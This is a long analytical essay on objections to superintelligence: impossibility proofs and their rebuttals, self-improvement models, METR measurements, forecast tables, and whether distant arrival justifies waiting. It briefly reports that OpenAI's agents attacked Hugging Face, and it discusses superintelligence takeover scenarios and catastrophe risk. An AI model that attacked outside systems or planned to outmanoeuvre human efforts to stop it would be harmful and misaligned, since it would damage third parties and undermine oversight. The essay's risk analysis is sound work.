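Turing also collected claims about what a machine will never be able to do, such as have a sense of humour, learn from experience, fall in love, or enjoy strawberries and cream. He noticed that people usually give no reason for these claims, and suspected that they generalise from the machines they have seen, as English children may conclude that everybody speaks English. The machines of his day could do little because they had so little storage. He put the capacity of the Manchester computer at about 165,000 binary digits, or roughly 20 kilobytes.

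One item on Turing's list, that a machine can never do anything really new, goes back to Ada Lovelace. She wrote in the 1840s that Charles Babbage's planned Analytical Engine had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Turing answered that machines often surprised him, because he hadn't worked out all the consequences of his own instructions. A critic could object that a machine can surprise someone without being original. Turing also gave a better answer, asking how anyone can be sure that their own original work didn't grow from what others taught them.

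Turing thought it would be idiotic to build a machine that enjoys strawberries, but that lacking such pleasures might make it harder for a machine to be friends with people. This is a fair point about what such machines would be like, but a machine doesn't need friends to outperform people at research.

### A proof that learning cannot work

Van Rooij and colleagues accept that thinking is a kind of computation and that a thinking machine is therefore possible in principle. They claim to have proved that training on data cannot produce one in a feasible amount of time. This would be a very strong result, because all leading AI systems learn from data.

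They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to train a program to behave like a person. She can collect as many examples as she has time for, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it. The examples contain no errors, she may use any learning method that anybody will ever invent, and a suitable program is guaranteed to exist. Her standard for success is very low. If 4 out of 100 possible behaviours would be human-like in some situation, a program that picks at random succeeds 4 per cent of the time, and hers has to do only slightly better. She doesn't have to succeed on every attempt.

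Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that her problem is still intractable, meaning that the resources she needs grow very rapidly as the situations get more complex. For example, a method that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about a million steps when n is 20. When n is 100, a computer that performs a billion steps a second would need about 40 trillion years to finish.

The proof starts from a different problem, which Shuichi Hirahara proved intractable in 2022. Somebody receives examples that each consist of a string of bits and a label, 0 or 1. They know that either a short, efficient program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. They have to find out which. The proof then goes like this:

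1. Suppose that Dr. Ingenia has a fast learning method.
2. Run it several times on Hirahara's examples, and test each resulting program on new examples.
3. If the best program clearly beats guessing, a perfect program exists. If it doesn't, no perfect program exists.
4. This would quickly solve a problem that nobody can solve quickly, so the fast learning method can't exist.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds the error in step 2. Dr. Ingenia's method has to learn human behaviour, but the proof uses it on examples that may look nothing like human behaviour. The labels could have been produced by a cryptographic hash function, for instance, which scrambles data so thoroughly that nobody can work backwards. The appendix to the proof assumes a method that can learn from any kind of examples. Computer scientists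 already knew that no such method exists, but Dr. Ingenia doesn't need one, because human behaviour has a great deal of structure. For example, chess players follow the rules, and people writing English mostly follow its grammar.

Guerzhoy also shows that the proof would rule out things engineers have already done. If we replace "human behaviour" with "the right labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a standard collection, every step still holds. The proof would then imply that no program can learn to label those photographs, but programs have been learning to do so since 2012. By the same reasoning, no program could even learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

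Van Rooij and colleagues argue that real engineers face a harder problem than Dr. Ingenia, because real data is messy and incomplete. Her problem is easier in that respect, but it is much harder in another, because her method must work on any examples at all. So the real problem could be easier than hers. They also argue that nobody can build a mind piece by piece, because putting the pieces together would solve the same intractable problem. That argument depends on the same faulty proof.

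A defender of the proof could point out that people can carry out complicated procedures with pen and paper, including encryption, so some human behaviour may be impossible to learn. Guerzhoy answers that nobody can predict what a person will write when she encrypts a message with a secret key, and that this isn't an interesting failure. To repair the proof, somebody would have to define human-like behaviour mathematically and account for inductive biases, a learning method's built-in assumptions about which patterns are likely. Image-recognition networks owe much of their success to assumptions that suit photographs, and there might be assumptions that suit human behaviour too.

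Even if the proof were repaired, it would not rule out superintelligence, because Dr. Ingenia's goal is a machine that behaves like a person. A superintelligence has to outperform people, which is a different task. Chess engines can beat grandmasters without predicting their moves, and a program can learn from whether it won a game or proved a theorem without learning from human behaviour.

Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that human-like intelligence is learnable in practice, and no theorem shows that it is. Van Rooij and colleagues are right to object when companies call human-like AI inevitable, and they are also right that a system can look human in easy tests and fail in harder ones.

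### Minds as complex systems

In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) defend their earlier book's claim that artificial general intelligence is mathematically impossible. They argue that human beings, and the processes that make them intelligent, are complex systems whose behaviour no model can capture. They believe machines will never have the models they would need to cope in open-ended environments.

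Part of their case is that these environments are "non-ergodic". A process is ergodic if a long enough record of it shows how it behaves in general, as a record of dice throws does. Human history isn't ergodic. Nobody in 1990 could have learned from past data how people would use smartphones. Turing described a related difficulty in physics, where moving a single electron by a billionth of a centimetre might decide whether an avalanche kills a man a year later.

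These observations are correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them. People live in the same unpredictable world without a complete model of it, so intelligence can't require one. A machine also doesn't need a model of a human mind to do a person's work better, just as aeroplanes fly without modelling birds. Suppose the world is so unpredictable that no person or machine can be right about some kind of event more than 70 per cent of the time. If people are right 60 per cent of the time, a machine can still beat them by being right 65 per cent of the time.

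Landgrebe and Smith also reply to two theoretical arguments for AI. One relies on universal approximation theorems, which show that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function over a limited range of inputs as closely as desired. The other relies on the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, which holds that a universal computer can simulate any physical process. They have good reason to doubt both arguments. The theorems show that a suitable network exists, but not how to find it or how much data that would take. The principle is a conjecture about physics, and even if a simulation is possible, it could take longer than the age of the universe to run. But the weakness of these two arguments doesn't show that AI will fail.

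They also argue that contaminated and badly built tests make AI look better than it is. Such flaws are a reason to distrust particular scores, but they don't limit what future machines could do.

The useful part of Landgrebe and Smith's argument is about what a superintelligence could do once it existed. In some frightening scenarios, a machine foresees every human response years in advance. If society is as unpredictable as they believe, no machine could do that, however intelligent. It would have to revise its plans as events unfolded, as people do, which might give people more chances to stop it.

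### Whether anything can be smarter overall

In his essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, as quoted by Russell, Wired magazine's founding editor Kevin Kelly argues that "intelligence is not a single dimension", so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. Russell partly agrees. He accepts that one person may have better spatial skills and another better social skills, and that it makes no sense to ask whether AlphaGo is more intelligent than Google's search engine.

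Russell's first answer is that a machine could be better than people in every dimension that matters, which would make it smarter even by Kelly's standard. He also answers that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memories than humans for things like sequences of digits. By Kelly's reasoning, people are therefore not smarter than chimpanzees, but chimpanzees survive only because people let them.

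The memory result is less certain than it sounds in the argument, since people seem to reach the same level with practice. But any skill at which an animal beats people would support the argument equally well. A better objection is that humans gained power over chimpanzees through language and a culture that stored what earlier generations had learned, as well as through individual intelligence. A human child raised alone in a forest would have no such power. Machines might have an advantage here too, because they can copy what they have learned directly to one another.

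Whether the lack of a single scale matters depends on how much each skill counts. Suppose a machine scores 90 for planning, 90 for research and 40 for reading people's moods, and a person scores 50, 50 and 60. Neither is better at everything, but with equal weights the machine scores much higher overall. The person scores higher only if reading moods counts for more than two thirds of the total. There may be jobs like that, but they would not protect people from a machine that plans much better than they do.

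*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) makes Kelly's point precise. It considers a system's average performance across a set of tasks and lets the mix of tasks vary. The lowest possible average is the system's score on its worst task, because the mix might contain only that task. A system that scores 99 per cent on nine tasks and 20 per cent on a tenth averages 91 per cent on an even mix, but 20 per cent on a mix containing only the tenth. So nobody can call a system generally intelligent based on its average performance without specifying which tasks count or requiring it to do well at all of them.

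This is a useful demand to make of anyone who announces that general intelligence has arrived, but people would fail the same test, since everyone is very bad at something. An essay in The Hinternet, an online magazine, shows why the definition matters. Its author had argued that artificial general intelligence is impossible, taking it to mean a system that can perform any intellectual task a human can. After readers objected, the author conceded that supporters mean a system that could *learn* to perform any such task. Such a system wouldn't have to know Karakalpak, a Turkic language of Central Asia, before encountering it.

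A related argument is that every mind involves trade-offs, so a machine that gains in one respect must lose in another. Erik Hoel expanded on Kelly's argument, and *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* replies to both that the trade-offs limiting human thought don't limit artificial minds. This is plausible where the limits come from biology. A bigger brain needs more food and makes birth more dangerous, but a company can expand a data centre. Machines will still have trade-offs, for instance between speed and accuracy, but these need not keep them at a human level of ability.

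Machine learning also has "no free lunch" theorems, which show, roughly, that no learning method beats another on average across all conceivable problems. But most conceivable problems are pure noise, which nobody needs a machine to solve. Van Rooij and colleagues' proof makes a similar mistake by requiring a method to learn from any possible set of examples.

### Arguments against runaway improvement

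Some arguments that people cite to show superintelligence can never be built are really about how quickly AI would improve. Swoboda and colleagues trace the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which a machine rapidly improves itself, to the mathematician I. J. Good in 1965. In 2009, a panel of AI researchers convened by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence reported "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion" (quoted by Yampolskiy).

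The AI researcher François Chollet set out a fuller case in 2017. He argued that no human brain has ever designed something more intelligent than itself, and that such advances come from many people working over generations. In his view, most of what a person can do depends on tools, language and institutions, so a cleverer brain gains little on its own. He added that science already improves itself, because better instruments help scientists make better instruments, yet it has advanced at a fairly steady pace even though the number of scientists has grown enormously.

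Thorstad makes a similar case in more detail. He argues that good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, that a few slow steps can hold back a whole process, and that huge increases in computing power have often produced only modest gains in what computers can do. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that doubling the density of computer chips at the usual pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

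Whether self-improvement runs away depends on two quantities. Suppose that each doubling of an AI's ability takes *r* times as much research as the one before, but also makes research *s* times as fast. Each doubling then takes *r*/*s* times as long as the last. If the first doubling takes a year, ten doublings, which multiply ability by about 1,000, take this long:

| Time for each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings |
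|---|---|
| 25% less | 3.8 years |
| The same | 10 years |
| 10% more | 16 years |
| 50% more | 113 years |

Only the top row shows a runaway process, in which any number of doublings would fit into four years until some physical limit stopped them.

AI improvement could still speed up even if ideas get harder to find. Chip density doubled about 20 times over the period that Bloom and colleagues studied, so the 18-fold rise in work per doubling comes to about 15 per cent more work each time. If AI research followed the same pattern, improvement would speed up as long as each doubling of ability made research more than 15 per cent faster. Thorstad's point about slow steps matters here, because if half of all research time goes on experiments that no amount of intelligence can shorten, research can never go more than twice as fast, and later doublings will take longer and longer. Nobody has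 reliable values for *r* and *s*, and it isn't clear how to measure a doubling of ability.

Chollet's comparison with human brains is incomplete, because a company can run many copies of an AI at once. A million copies that share what they learn would be more like a civilisation than a single clever person. But they would still have to wait for experiments and for factories to make their chips.

Thorstad and Chollet may well be right that there will be no intelligence explosion. But in every row of the table, the machine ends up about 1,000 times as capable as it was at the start. Even if they are right, superintelligence could still arrive gradually, and that is enough for Russell's version of the worry.

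### Motives for saying never

Turing suspected that many people reject thinking machines because they don't like the idea. He called this the "Heads in the Sand" objection, which holds that the consequences of machines thinking would be too dreadful, so "let us hope and believe that they cannot do so". He wrote that people seldom put it so openly, but that it affects most people who think about the subject. He expected it to be strongest among intellectuals, because they value thinking more than others and tend to base their belief in human superiority on it. He thought they needed consolation more than a refutation.

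Yampolskiy lists the same objection among those that come from bias. He quotes the risk researcher Seth Baum, who suggests that superintelligence threatens people's sense of self-worth and that some may therefore reject information about it even if it is true. Russell attributes the AI100 sentence to tribalism, an instinct among AI researchers to defend their field against what they see as attacks. He finds it odd to defend AI by saying that it will never succeed.

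These guesses about motives may be right, but they don't show that the doubters are wrong. A patient who finds a lump has a strong motive to believe that it is harmless, and most lumps are harmless. People who believe in superintelligence have motives too. A company that sells AI can attract investors by saying that superintelligence is close, and a researcher may enjoy thinking that her work will decide the future of humanity. Either people can build a superintelligence or they can't, so one of the two beliefs must be true even though people have motives for holding both.

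## When superintelligence might arrive, and whether distance is a reason to wait

AI researchers have more often said that superintelligence is a long way off than that it is impossible. This objection combines a forecast that superintelligence will arrive late with advice that people can ignore it until it is closer. The two need to be assessed separately, because the advice could be bad even if the forecast is right.

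### Reasons to expect a long wait

LeCun thinks that language models will never reach human-level intelligence, and in September 2026 the magazine Alliancy reported that he still didn't consider them a viable path to it. He argues that text leaves out most of what a child learns by watching and touching things, and that a machine needs a model of the world in order to plan. He has also argued that a language model's errors build up. The model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. If each token has an independent chance e of taking the answer off course for good, an answer of n tokens stays on course with probability

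(1 − e)ⁿ

If e is 0.1 per cent, the chance of a correct answer is about 37 per cent for 1,000 tokens and less than 0.01 per cent for 10,000. But agents now finish many jobs in which they write far more than 10,000 tokens, so either e is tiny or, more likely, they recover from some of their errors. LeCun's point about text may hold up better. Even so, he doubts one method rather than human-level AI itself, and he has left Meta to work on a different method. If it succeeds, superintelligence could come sooner than his comments about language models suggest.

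Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has complained for years that language models are unreliable. If a job has ten steps that must all go right, and each succeeds 80 per cent of the time, the whole job succeeds only 11 per cent of the time. Raising that to 90 per cent requires each step to succeed about 99 per cent of the time. This helps explain why a model can impress people in a demonstration and disappoint them at work. Unreliability is a reason to expect a long wait for superintelligence only if reliability improves slowly, and researchers can measure how fast it improves.

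The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the fullest case for slow change in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity. Factory owners took decades to gain much from electric motors because they first had to rebuild their factories around the motors. Companies likewise need years, they argue, to turn a new AI method into products, and their customers need even longer to change how they work. They also doubt that AI will ever do much better than trained people at forecasting elections or persuading people to act against their own interests.

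So far the economy has behaved roughly as they expect. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, agrees that AI has not yet had large effects on GDP or employment. Their doubt about forecasting also still holds, but barely, because the best bots are now about as good as the professionals. But slow adoption by customers doesn't delay every effect of AI. An AI company can use a new model in its own research as soon as training ends, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face before OpenAI had released the model they ran on.

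Developers may also run short of data, electricity or money. If the largest training run cost $1 billion this year and the cost tripled every year, it would cost $729 billion six years later. Growth like that has to slow down, and progress might slow with it. For now, AI revenue is growing faster than forecasters expected. Todd writes that superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests, thought OpenAI and Anthropic would together reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. The two companies had reached $100 billion by July.

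### What the measurements show

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of progress. METR gives models software tasks that people have also done, and estimates how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete half the time. Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists some of the results:

| Model | Released | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
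| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

The figure for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain, with METR's confidence interval running from 5 to 66 hours. METR can locate a model's limit only if the model fails enough of the test tasks, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest. By May 2026, METR was calling any value above 16 hours unreliable.

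In November 2026, METR added much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that the abilities that matter for AI research are improving fast and getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, but judgement lags behind programming. METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

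A likely reason is that developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successes at a task. This works well in programming and maths, where a computer can check the answer. It is much harder to use for choosing a research direction, because nobody may know for months whether the choice was good. A superintelligence would need that kind of judgement, so these results are probably the best current evidence for a longer wait.

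Critics had already found other faults with the chart. Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, praises the care that went into METR's tasks but objects to measuring their difficulty by how long people take, and to counting a model as capable when it succeeds half the time. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, adds that the tasks leave out much of what makes real work hard. All of them can be scored by a computer, none involve other agents who get in the way, and few involve scarce resources or penalize mistakes. METR had listed these differences itself. Witkin also complains that the human completion times come from a small and biased sample of METR's peers.

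Suppose the critics are right and real work is ten times as hard as METR's tasks, so a model with a 16-hour horizon on the chart manages only 1.6 hours in an office. If horizons keep doubling every four months, as they recently have, they will grow tenfold in about 13 months and a hundredfold in about 27. A constant gap of either size between tests and real work would therefore delay each ability by a year or two, and the delay would be much longer only if the gap grew.

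Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap is growing. He looks at how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. From June to October 2026, the length of tasks that AI completed inside OpenAI with 80 per cent success grew much more slowly than an extrapolation of METR's chart predicts. Four months is a short period, and Naam uses little if any data from Anthropic, which has not published comparable figures. But his data come from real jobs, and if the gap is still widening in a year, that will be strong evidence against the shortest forecasts.

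Models have meanwhile made large gains in six months on ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like puzzles that people can solve without instructions but that were designed to be hard for AI. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best leading model scored 0.5 per cent. By the foundation's figures, Claude Opus 5 scored 30 per cent in July and GPT-6 Astra scored 63 per cent in September. Astra also scored 99.9 per cent with a different harness (the software that connects a model to the puzzles) that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's context. The foundation treats 63 per cent as the figure to compare with other models' scores, and it doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence.

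### How much AI speeds up its own development

Past trends may understate future progress, because AI companies now use their models to build better ones. METR spent 11 weeks studying this at Anthropic between August and October 2026, with access to internal data and staff. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate is based on benchmark scores, which have grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

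METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the change. It attributes about 80 per cent of the speed-up to the use of AI, though Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR considers this number very uncertain. In informal polls, employees estimated that the latest model made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these answers little weight, but they don't necessarily contradict its estimate. If AI made half of the company's work 12 times as fast and left the other half unchanged, the company's work as a whole would go about 1.85 times as fast.

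The estimate of a doubling is fragile. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Outsiders also can't check it properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) also quotes him as saying that AI is speeding up the company's research but "it's hard to say exactly how much".

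METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but METR thinks they may already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a "naive extrapolation" puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He also says METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up, which makes its finding more credible. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the study and has little confidence in that conclusion.

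### What forecasters expect

Forecasts differ by decades, partly because forecasters are predicting different events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a panel's estimates of when most of its members would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. AGI here means a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Such a system would be close to superintelligence.

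The AI Futures Project, whose members wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts an earlier step. This is the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for this from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August the project reported that its timelines had become slightly shorter again.

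The forecasting platform Metaculus asks about two kinds of general AI. A "weakly general" system has to pass a short list of tests, including a conversation test and an old video game. For the more demanding question, the system must also be able to assemble a complicated model car. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, now expects AGI in 2028 or 2029, though he doesn't list tests it would have to pass. In December 2025 he had said it could be five to ten years away.

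AI researchers have answered similar questions in large surveys. ViveUSA's *¿Cuándo la IA superará a los humanos?* describes one from October 2023 with 2,778 participants. The shortest forecast in the table comes from the investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report*. In *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, Jason Lee (2026) criticises the report for not defining AGI.

| Forecaster | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
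| *State of AI Report*, October 2026 | AGI, undefined | 2027 |
| Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | AI worth more to a company than all its programmers | mid-2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Weakly general AI | August 2028 |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | AGI | 2028 or 2029 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | General AI, including the model car | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Most of the panel agree AGI exists | 2047 |
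| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Most of the panel agree AGI exists | 2050 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines can take over every occupation | 2116 |

The two dates from the 2023 survey are inconsistent. An occupation is a set of tasks, so machines that outperform people at every task should be able to take over every occupation. Yet the researchers' two dates are 69 years apart, which suggests that the wording of the questions influenced their answers more than any considered view of the future did. Their date for machines outperforming people at every task was also 13 years earlier than the one in a similar survey in 2022.

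Hassabis and Benaich have other weaknesses as sources. Hassabis runs a company that sells AI, and he has acknowledged that he used some urgent language to make governments and the public take the subject seriously. He also says current systems still lack continuous learning, dependable memory and consistent reasoning. Benaich scores his own predictions each year, which is rare. Of the ten he made in 2025, two came true, five partly came true and three failed. But nobody will be able to score "AGI 2027" fairly without a definition of AGI.

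The careers organisation 80,000 Hours reviewed five kinds of forecast in *Shrinking AGI timelines*. Every group of forecasters had shortened its estimates in recent years, and none seemed especially reliable. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel may be underestimating the pace of AI progress. Its experts gave a median forecast of 3.4 hours for the longest software task that AI would complete with 80 per cent success by the end of 2026. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos reached 3 hours and 6 minutes in May, before the survey had closed.

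A faster pace of research could bring the later dates much closer. If AGI is 24 years away at the old pace, it is about 17 years away at 1.4 times that pace and 12 years away at double the pace. This adjustment is too large if the forecasters had already expected AI to speed up research. It also holds only if one company's speed-up spreads to the whole industry and lasts.

### Confident forecasts that failed

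Russell's example of misplaced doubt is Rutherford's dismissal of atomic power as "moonshine" on September 11, 1933. The next day, Szilard read about the speech in London and, by his own later account, thought of the nuclear chain reaction while crossing a street. In a chain reaction, a neutron splits an atom, which releases energy and more neutrons, which split more atoms. If the number of atoms split doubled at each step, 80 steps would split about 10²⁴ atoms, roughly the number in half a kilogram of uranium.

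The one-day gap makes the history look simpler than it was. Rutherford was talking about firing particles at atoms, which takes more energy than it releases, and he was right that this method would never power anything. Szilard patented his idea in 1934 without knowing which element would make it work, and he tried the wrong ones for years. Chemists in Berlin did not discover that uranium splits until December 1938, and the first reactor started up in December 1942. The historian John Jenkin has argued that Rutherford privately took atomic energy more seriously and advised a senior British official to keep an eye on it.

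So Rutherford is a good example of an expert who was right about the known method and wrong about the future. But Russell chose the example because the sceptic was wrong, and it is just as easy to find experts who promised too much. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous catalogue, includes these:

| Who and when | Prediction | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, 1958 | A computer will be world chess champion | 1968 |
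| Herbert Simon, 1965 | Machines will do any work a man can do | 1985 |
| I. J. Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine will probably exist | 2000 |
| Marvin Minsky, 1970 | A machine will match an average person's general intelligence | 1978 |
| Hans Moravec, 1988 | Computers will have humanlike abilities | 2010 |

Minsky later said that a journalist had misquoted him, but the others were leading researchers who made similar mistakes in their own field. Simon and Newell's chess champion arrived in 1997, after 39 years instead of ten. These failures show that experts in AI, even its founders, can misjudge how long advances will take. They don't show how often such predictions fail, because the list leaves out the successes.

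Recent forecasts, by contrast, have mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd compared predictions with what happened over 18 months and found that superforecasters, the public and AI experts had nearly all expected slower progress. In August 2025 he expected AI to score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, by the end of 2026. It had scored 94 per cent by September that year. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for AI solving a major open problem in mathematics was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed to have solved one, but mathematicians have not yet confirmed it.

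Only the heads of AI companies were generally too optimistic, and Todd suggests reading their "six months" as six to eighteen months. His comparison somewhat favours the optimists, because most of the questions concern benchmarks and revenue, where progress has been fastest. The result also supports his own position, since he argued in early 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility. But he also published his own misses, which were large. After so many errors in both directions, nobody should be very confident either that superintelligence will arrive by 2030 or that it won't arrive this century.

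### Whether late means ignorable

In March 2016 Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, surveyed fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. He asked one question, when they thought people would achieve superintelligence as Bostrom defined it. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the answers of the 80 fellows, out of 193, who replied:

| Answer | Share |
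|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% |
| In the next 10 to 25 years | 7.5% |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% |
| Never | 25% |

The fellows were right about the first ten years, which ended in March 2026 without a superintelligence. But Etzioni went further, calling 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluding that few experts saw AI as a threat to humanity.

Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous. Russell had answered "more than 25 years", so Etzioni counted him among the people who saw no threat. But Russell's worry never depended on an early date. In his Scientific American article that June, he had written that there were "probably decades in which to plan".

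Dafoe and Russell also cite a survey by Bostrom in which more than half of the leading researchers who replied saw at least a 15 per cent chance that human-level AI would turn out badly. Bad outcomes ranged from "on balance bad" to existential catastrophe, so the result doesn't show that half of them feared extinction. Dafoe and Russell overreach when they say that Etzioni could equally have reported that 75 per cent of experts think superintelligence is inevitable. His respondents said when they expected it, which is weaker than calling it inevitable. But Dafoe and Russell are right on the main point, because an arrival date alone doesn't show how dangerous something will be.

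In his reply, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and maintained that scientists should assess claims about AI risk with data. He did not defend the inference from "more than 25 years" to "no threat".

Dafoe and Russell argue that, by Etzioni's logic, people should also ignore climate change, since much of its harm lies decades ahead. The comparison counters the claim that distant harms never matter, but it is a weaker argument for acting on AI now. Each year's emissions add to the warming, whereas a year of ignoring superintelligence does no harm if enough time remains to prepare.

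The best-known version of the argument for waiting comes from Andrew Ng, a leading AI researcher, who compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell replies that if astronomers found an asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start working on a solution, because nobody can say in advance how long one will take.

An asteroid is also easier to deflect early. If we ignore the curve of its orbit, a push that changes its speed by one centimetre a second moves it about 6,300 kilometres off course over 20 years, roughly the radius of the Earth. Over one year, the same push moves it only about 315 kilometres. But astronomers would know the asteroid's path and the laws that govern it. Nobody knows what a superintelligence will look like, so early work might address the wrong problem and achieve nothing.

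Russell also rejects the Mars comparison because nobody is trying to move billions of people there, while companies are putting enormous resources into more capable AI. He instead compares AI research to a plan to move the human race to Mars with no thought about what to breathe on arrival. That description was fairer in 2019 than it is now, since the leading companies employ safety researchers and publish risk reports. His point about effort still holds, because people don't need to worry about a problem that nobody is on the way to creating, and Ng's comparison works only if AI is such a problem.

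### The date and the time needed to prepare

Waiting is safe only if people can finish preparing before superintelligence arrives. If preparation takes L years and starts in year S, the risk of being unprepared is the probability that superintelligence arrives before year S + L.

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gives a median 80 per cent chance that most of its members will agree AGI exists before 2100. If that happens, the panel gives a 25 per cent chance that it happens by 2039, 50 per cent by 2050 and 75 per cent by 2065. Multiplying each figure by 80 per cent gives an overall chance of about 20 per cent by 2039, 40 per cent by 2050 and 60 per cent by 2065. These results are approximate, because multiplying the medians of two questions does not exactly reproduce what any panel member believes.

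So a median date of 2050 doesn't mean that people have until 2050. The table assumes that the probability rises evenly between those years.

| Time needed to prepare | Chance AGI comes first if work starts in 2026 | Chance AGI comes first if work starts in 2037 |
|---|---|---|
| 13 years | 20% | 40% |
| 24 years | 40% | 55% |

If preparation takes 13 years, each year of delay adds nearly two percentage points to the chance of being unready. Nobody knows how long preparation will take. In 1960, Wiener described the problem of giving a machine the right purpose, and Dafoe and Russell wrote in 2016 that it was still unsolved, though few people had worked on it for most of that time. Other preparations are quicker. A company could rehearse a shutdown this year, and Congress could pass a law in months if it wanted to.

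Suppose, for illustration, that an unprepared arrival would lead to catastrophe one time in 20. If preparation takes 13 years, starting in 2026 leaves a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe, and waiting until 2037 raises it to 2 per cent. If the catastrophe were extinction, the extra percentage point would amount to 80 million expected deaths among people alive today. A sceptic who puts the chance of AGI at an eighth of the panel's figures would still get ten million expected deaths. A late median date is therefore not enough to show that waiting is harmless. A sceptic would have to argue that preparation will be quick or that an unprepared arrival would almost certainly go well.

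### The case for waiting anyway

Early research can easily go in the wrong direction. In 2016 Russell hoped that machines would learn human values mainly by observing people's choices. Developers have since built the leading systems by training them on text and then rewarding good answers, and much of the earlier theory applies to them only loosely. If research done now has a one in ten chance of applying to the machine that eventually arrives, and research done five years before its arrival has a six in ten chance, then a year of work now is worth a sixth as much as a year of work then.

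That is a strong argument against spending most of the effort early, but it doesn't support doing nothing. Nobody will announce when superintelligence is five years away, and a field that had waited until then would have few trained people. Some research also has to happen in sequence, so hiring more researchers can't make up for a late start. Szilard spent years on the wrong elements, but because he had started early, he recognised the danger as soon as he heard about uranium fission. In 1939 he helped draft the letter in which Albert Einstein warned the American president about atomic bombs.

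Attention is also scarce, and an official who spends a week on superintelligence can't spend that week on fraud or on biased software that is hurting people now. Repeated warnings also lose their effect when nothing happens, and the failed promises of the 1960s show how long a false alarm about AI could last. These drawbacks are real, but they grow with the size of the effort. A few hundred researchers take very little attention away from other problems, while a large programme needs a better justification.

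The most serious objection is that small probabilities of enormous harms can seem to justify anything. If a project has a one in a billion chance of saving eight billion people, it saves eight lives on average. If we count 10¹⁶ people who might live in the future, the same project saves an average of ten million. An advocate can defend almost any expense by imagining a larger future, and nobody can check whether the probability was one in a billion or one in a trillion.

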